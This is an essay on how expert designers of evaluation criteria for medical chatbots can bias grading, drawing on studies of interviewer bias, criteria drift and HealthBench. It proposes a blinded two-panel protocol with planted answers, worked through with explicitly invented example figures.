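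Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Those who stated a preference chose the interviewer's video by about 2.5 to 1. Among auto rickshaw drivers who met a foreign researcher with a translator, the ratio was 5 to 1. Among students at an elite university who met a local researcher, it was 1.7 to 1, which could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate.

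| Who chose the worse video | Nobody claimed it | Foreign interviewer claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers (50 in each group) | 4 | 27 |
| University students (50 in each group) | 1 | 10 |

The students are more like an expert panel than the drivers, because they were educated, used to technology and close to the interviewer in status. A fifth of them still chose an obviously worse video after an interview of two or three minutes. Doctors on a panel know far more about medical explanations than these students knew about video players, which should protect them somewhat from this bias. But the doctors may have worked with the developer for months, and the developer pays them. Dell and colleagues measured only what people said, so we can't tell how many of the students thought the worse video looked better and how many were being polite.

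### Judging the chatbot or refining the criteria?

Experts can also lose track of what they are judging. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a US university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers worked in the team throughout.

The developers drafted criteria for an LLM judge and held three workshops with two teaching experts each. The experts read the chatbot's answers beside the judge's scores and suggested changes to the criteria, but they often judged the chatbot instead. One said, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing." The researchers blame inexperience with such sessions, the unfamiliar idea of an LLM judge, and too little time.

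The confusion matters because an expert who likes an answer that fails a criterion can either let the failing grade stand or rewrite the criterion. If she grades and rewrites in the same session, the criteria can gradually shift to match whatever the chatbot already does, and the final scores won't show the shift.

In this project the roles then merged further, until the people who built the chatbot also graded it, tuned its judge and decided which criteria mattered. The team had asked experts to grade answers, but reading whole conversations and justifying every score proved too tedious. The developers took over because they felt that the workshops had taught them how the experts would grade. They also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. If most answers scored perfectly on a criterion, they took that as a sign that it might not be important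 and tried others that might separate their model from a standard GPT model. Each decision saved time for a team of three.

The experts had mixed motives. They were paid by the hour, several trusted the project because colleagues ran it, and one looked forward to telling lecturers "I know the designers". Another valued being included as a sceptic. Szymanski and colleagues did not compare the experts' scores with outsiders' scores, so the study shows how rater capture could arise in an ordinary project, but not whether it did.

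### Who wrote HealthBench, and who graded it?

HealthBench keeps the roles further apart. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether a model's answers meet them. OpenAI then compared GPT-4.1's grades with grades from physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that these physicians were 186 of the same 262. They also cite the HealthBench paper's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%.

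The physicians who checked HealthBench's grader answered yes-or-no questions about stated criteria, which leaves less room for pride than the overall grades that the creators of the exam tasks gave, unblinded, in *BenGER*. But all of these physicians belonged to the group that wrote HealthBench. Their grades can show whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as they would, but not whether other physicians would have chosen the same criteria or given them the same weights.

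The check also covered only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 35,028 (85%) each belonged to a single conversation and so fell outside that check. Other projects build on the same physicians' choices, such as *Health-SCORE* (2026), which condensed part of HealthBench's rubrics into 29 general criteria for training models. GPT-4.1's role raises a separate concern, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLM judges overrate their own answers even when they follow HealthBench's criteria.

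### What designers know that outsiders don't

A good reason to let the designers grade is that Ames, Bose and Cole know why they wrote the norm and which cases they had in mind. They would recognise "see a doctor if anything changes" as the empty warning they were trying to prevent, but an outsider might give it full marks.

Grading also shows people what their criteria should have been. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners write tests for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted answers if most of the items were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to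 know until you see it." The researchers call this criteria drift and doubt that more time would have ended it.

If criteria develop in this way, giving outsiders a first draft would be a mistake, because they would apply rules that the experts who wrote them would soon have changed. But the proper-noun example also shows a danger, because the two participants relaxed their rule after seeing the model break it. Shankar and colleagues describe the result as "a dependent, rather than independent assessment of quality". If the three doctors read the new model's answers and decide that "see a doctor if anything changes" counts as a tripwire after all, the model's score will rise without any change in its answers.

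So designers should grade during development, when the purpose is to improve the criteria, and record each change with the answer that prompted it. They should settle the wording before the final comparison. If outsiders later find a gap in the wording, the developer can fill it in the next version and rerun the comparison on new questions.

In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for combining the roles. Their subject is recommender systems, which choose the songs, articles or products that people see. Companies normally let users react to finished designs, but the companies decide what counts as success. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, and others whom a system affects, to be full partners in both design and evaluation. On this view, removing co-designers from the evaluation could return control to the company.

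That objection is fair when the developer's own staff run the evaluation, but separate panels don't have to exclude any group. Patients can sit on both the design panel and the grading panel, as long as they are different patients. The designers can also help decide what the evaluation measures, and can comment on the results, without supplying the scores.

### Does a reputation keep experts independent?

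Another answer, from Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, is to choose well-known experts and publish their names. The company argues that such experts are harder to pressure or capture because their public reputations give them more to lose. It gives no data to support this claim, and it has a commercial interest in it because it supplies such panels.

The claim is plausible for misconduct that others could detect. A famous doctor who took money to praise a dangerous model would risk her career. But nobody could detect an extra half-point she sincerely gave to answers written in her own style. Her reputation might even add to the bias, because if the developer announces that Ames helped write its norms, a poor result will embarrass Ames too.

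Experts who testify in court put their names to their opinions and can face cross-examination. Yet *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes research in which forensic experts' scores favoured the side that had hired them. It adds that these experts see bias more readily in their colleagues than in themselves, and suggest willpower and introspection as remedies. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* points to less deliberate causes, including feeling part of a team and tending to give more weight to evidence that suits the client.

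*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that most of the court evidence comes from real cases, which cannot show why the experts leaned as they did. Lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them. Either way, publishing the experts' names did not keep their scores neutral, but it does let readers look up what a named expert has written, advised on or been paid for.

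### A workable protocol

The developer should form two panels before the first workshop. It could recruit twice as many doctors as it needs and draw lots to decide who joins the design panel. The rest would not attend the workshops or see the example answers until the final comparison. The panels would then differ only by chance and by what happened in the workshops, though any bias toward recruiting sympathetic doctors would still affect both. All the doctors would receive a fixed fee, and someone outside the product team would decide whom to hire again.

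After the designers have fixed the norm's wording, someone from neither panel collects new questions, because the designers may have fitted the norm to the cases they discussed. If the workshops used questions about coughs and headaches, the comparison should include questions about rashes and back pain.

Both panels then score answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. *ConRub-Med* (2026) hid more than this when it asked two experts to rate 272 rubric criteria written by AI models. It hid how each criterion was produced, which model wrote it and what the reference answer was. Blinding is harder for explanations, because the designers will recognise a line that begins "Tripwires:". After scoring, the developer should therefore ask the raters to guess which version produced each answer. If the designers guess correctly 90% of the time, hiding the labels achieved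 little.

The outsiders should score each answer overall before they see the rubric, then grade it against the rubric. If the new version wins by a wide margin with the rubric but barely wins without it, the rubric may match the model too closely, or it may have drawn attention to something the outsiders had missed. Testing the answers on patients could help show which explanation is right.

Everyone's role should be public. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is a good example. Of its 14 clinicians, two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Everyone involved in annotation, review or adjudication declared any interest in the models, related products or organisations that write guidelines, and nobody with a direct conflict made the final decision on the criterion concerned. A developer should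 also disclose who attended which workshop and who hopes for more work. It should announce the comparison in advance and publish both panels' scores whatever the result, since Wolf and colleagues recommend registering evaluations beforehand to limit selective reporting.

Finally, the developer mixes in planted answers of the same four kinds as in the test for one author's style. An answer that breaks the norm in the house style might be "Tripwires: any change in your condition." One that meets the norm in a different style might be "If you cough up blood, or have to stop for breath in the middle of a sentence, call us the same day." The planted answers serve the same purpose as the degraded video in Bangalore, because the developer knows in advance which answers deserve the better score. The person who writes them should not grade, and a designer who has left the grading panel can confirm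 that each one meets or breaks the norm as intended.

### A gap of half a point

Suppose the designers score the new version 0.8 points above the old one on a five-point scale, and the outsiders score it 0.3 points above. The designers may be rewarding their own style, noticing improvements that the outsiders miss, or both. The developer can't tell from these two numbers how much each contributes to the 0.5-point gap. Averaging them to 0.55 would assume that exactly half of the gap comes from improvements the outsiders missed.

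The planted answers help to separate the two. Here are some invented results.

| Planted answer | Designers' mean | Outsiders' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the norm, house style | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Meets the norm, other style | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Breaks the norm, house style | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Breaks the norm, other style | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The designers give 0.5 points for the house style alone, and the outsiders give nothing for it. The designers give 0.8 points for meeting the norm, and the outsiders give 0.6.

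The developer also needs to count how much the model changed. Say the share of answers in the house style rose by 80 percentage points between the two versions, and the share that met the norm rose by 50. The designers' preference for the new version should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the outsiders' should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which are the results the developer saw. The gap divides into

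$$\underbrace{0.8 \times (0.5 - 0)}_{\text{house style}} + \underbrace{0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.6)}_{\text{meeting the norm}} = 0.4 + 0.1$$

Without the house style, the designers' estimate of the improvement falls from 0.8 to 0.4, close to the outsiders' 0.3. So four-fifths of the gap between the two groups comes from the house style, which the norm does not require.

The last 0.1 may come from the designers understanding better than the outsiders why a specific warning matters, or from overvaluing a norm because they wrote it. To help distinguish these, the developer could give a random half of the outsiders a short written explanation of the norm's purpose. If those outsiders began to give 0.8 points for meeting it, the designers' extra credit probably reflected knowledge, although the outsiders might also have guessed from the explanation what the developer hoped to see.

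If the gap had been the same but the designers had scored both styles of planted answer alike and marked down "any change in your condition" much more severely than the outsiders did, the developer would have good reason to take the designers' view seriously. A preference for the house style is not always bias, because a labelled line may help a worried patient find the warning. A test with patients would show whether it does. The calculation assumes that the effects of style and content simply add together, and that raters treat planted answers like real ones.

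Small panels make all of this uncertain. If the strength of preference for the new version varies between doctors on the same panel with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, then with six doctors on each panel, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.5 runs from about 0 to 1. With 20 on each, it runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. Having the same doctors score more answers would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from which doctors were on each panel. The preference for the house style is a little easier to establish, because the norm gives no credit for style and the designers' scores can be compared with zero. If that preference varies between doctors by the same amount, six designers would be just enough to show that it isn't due to chance.
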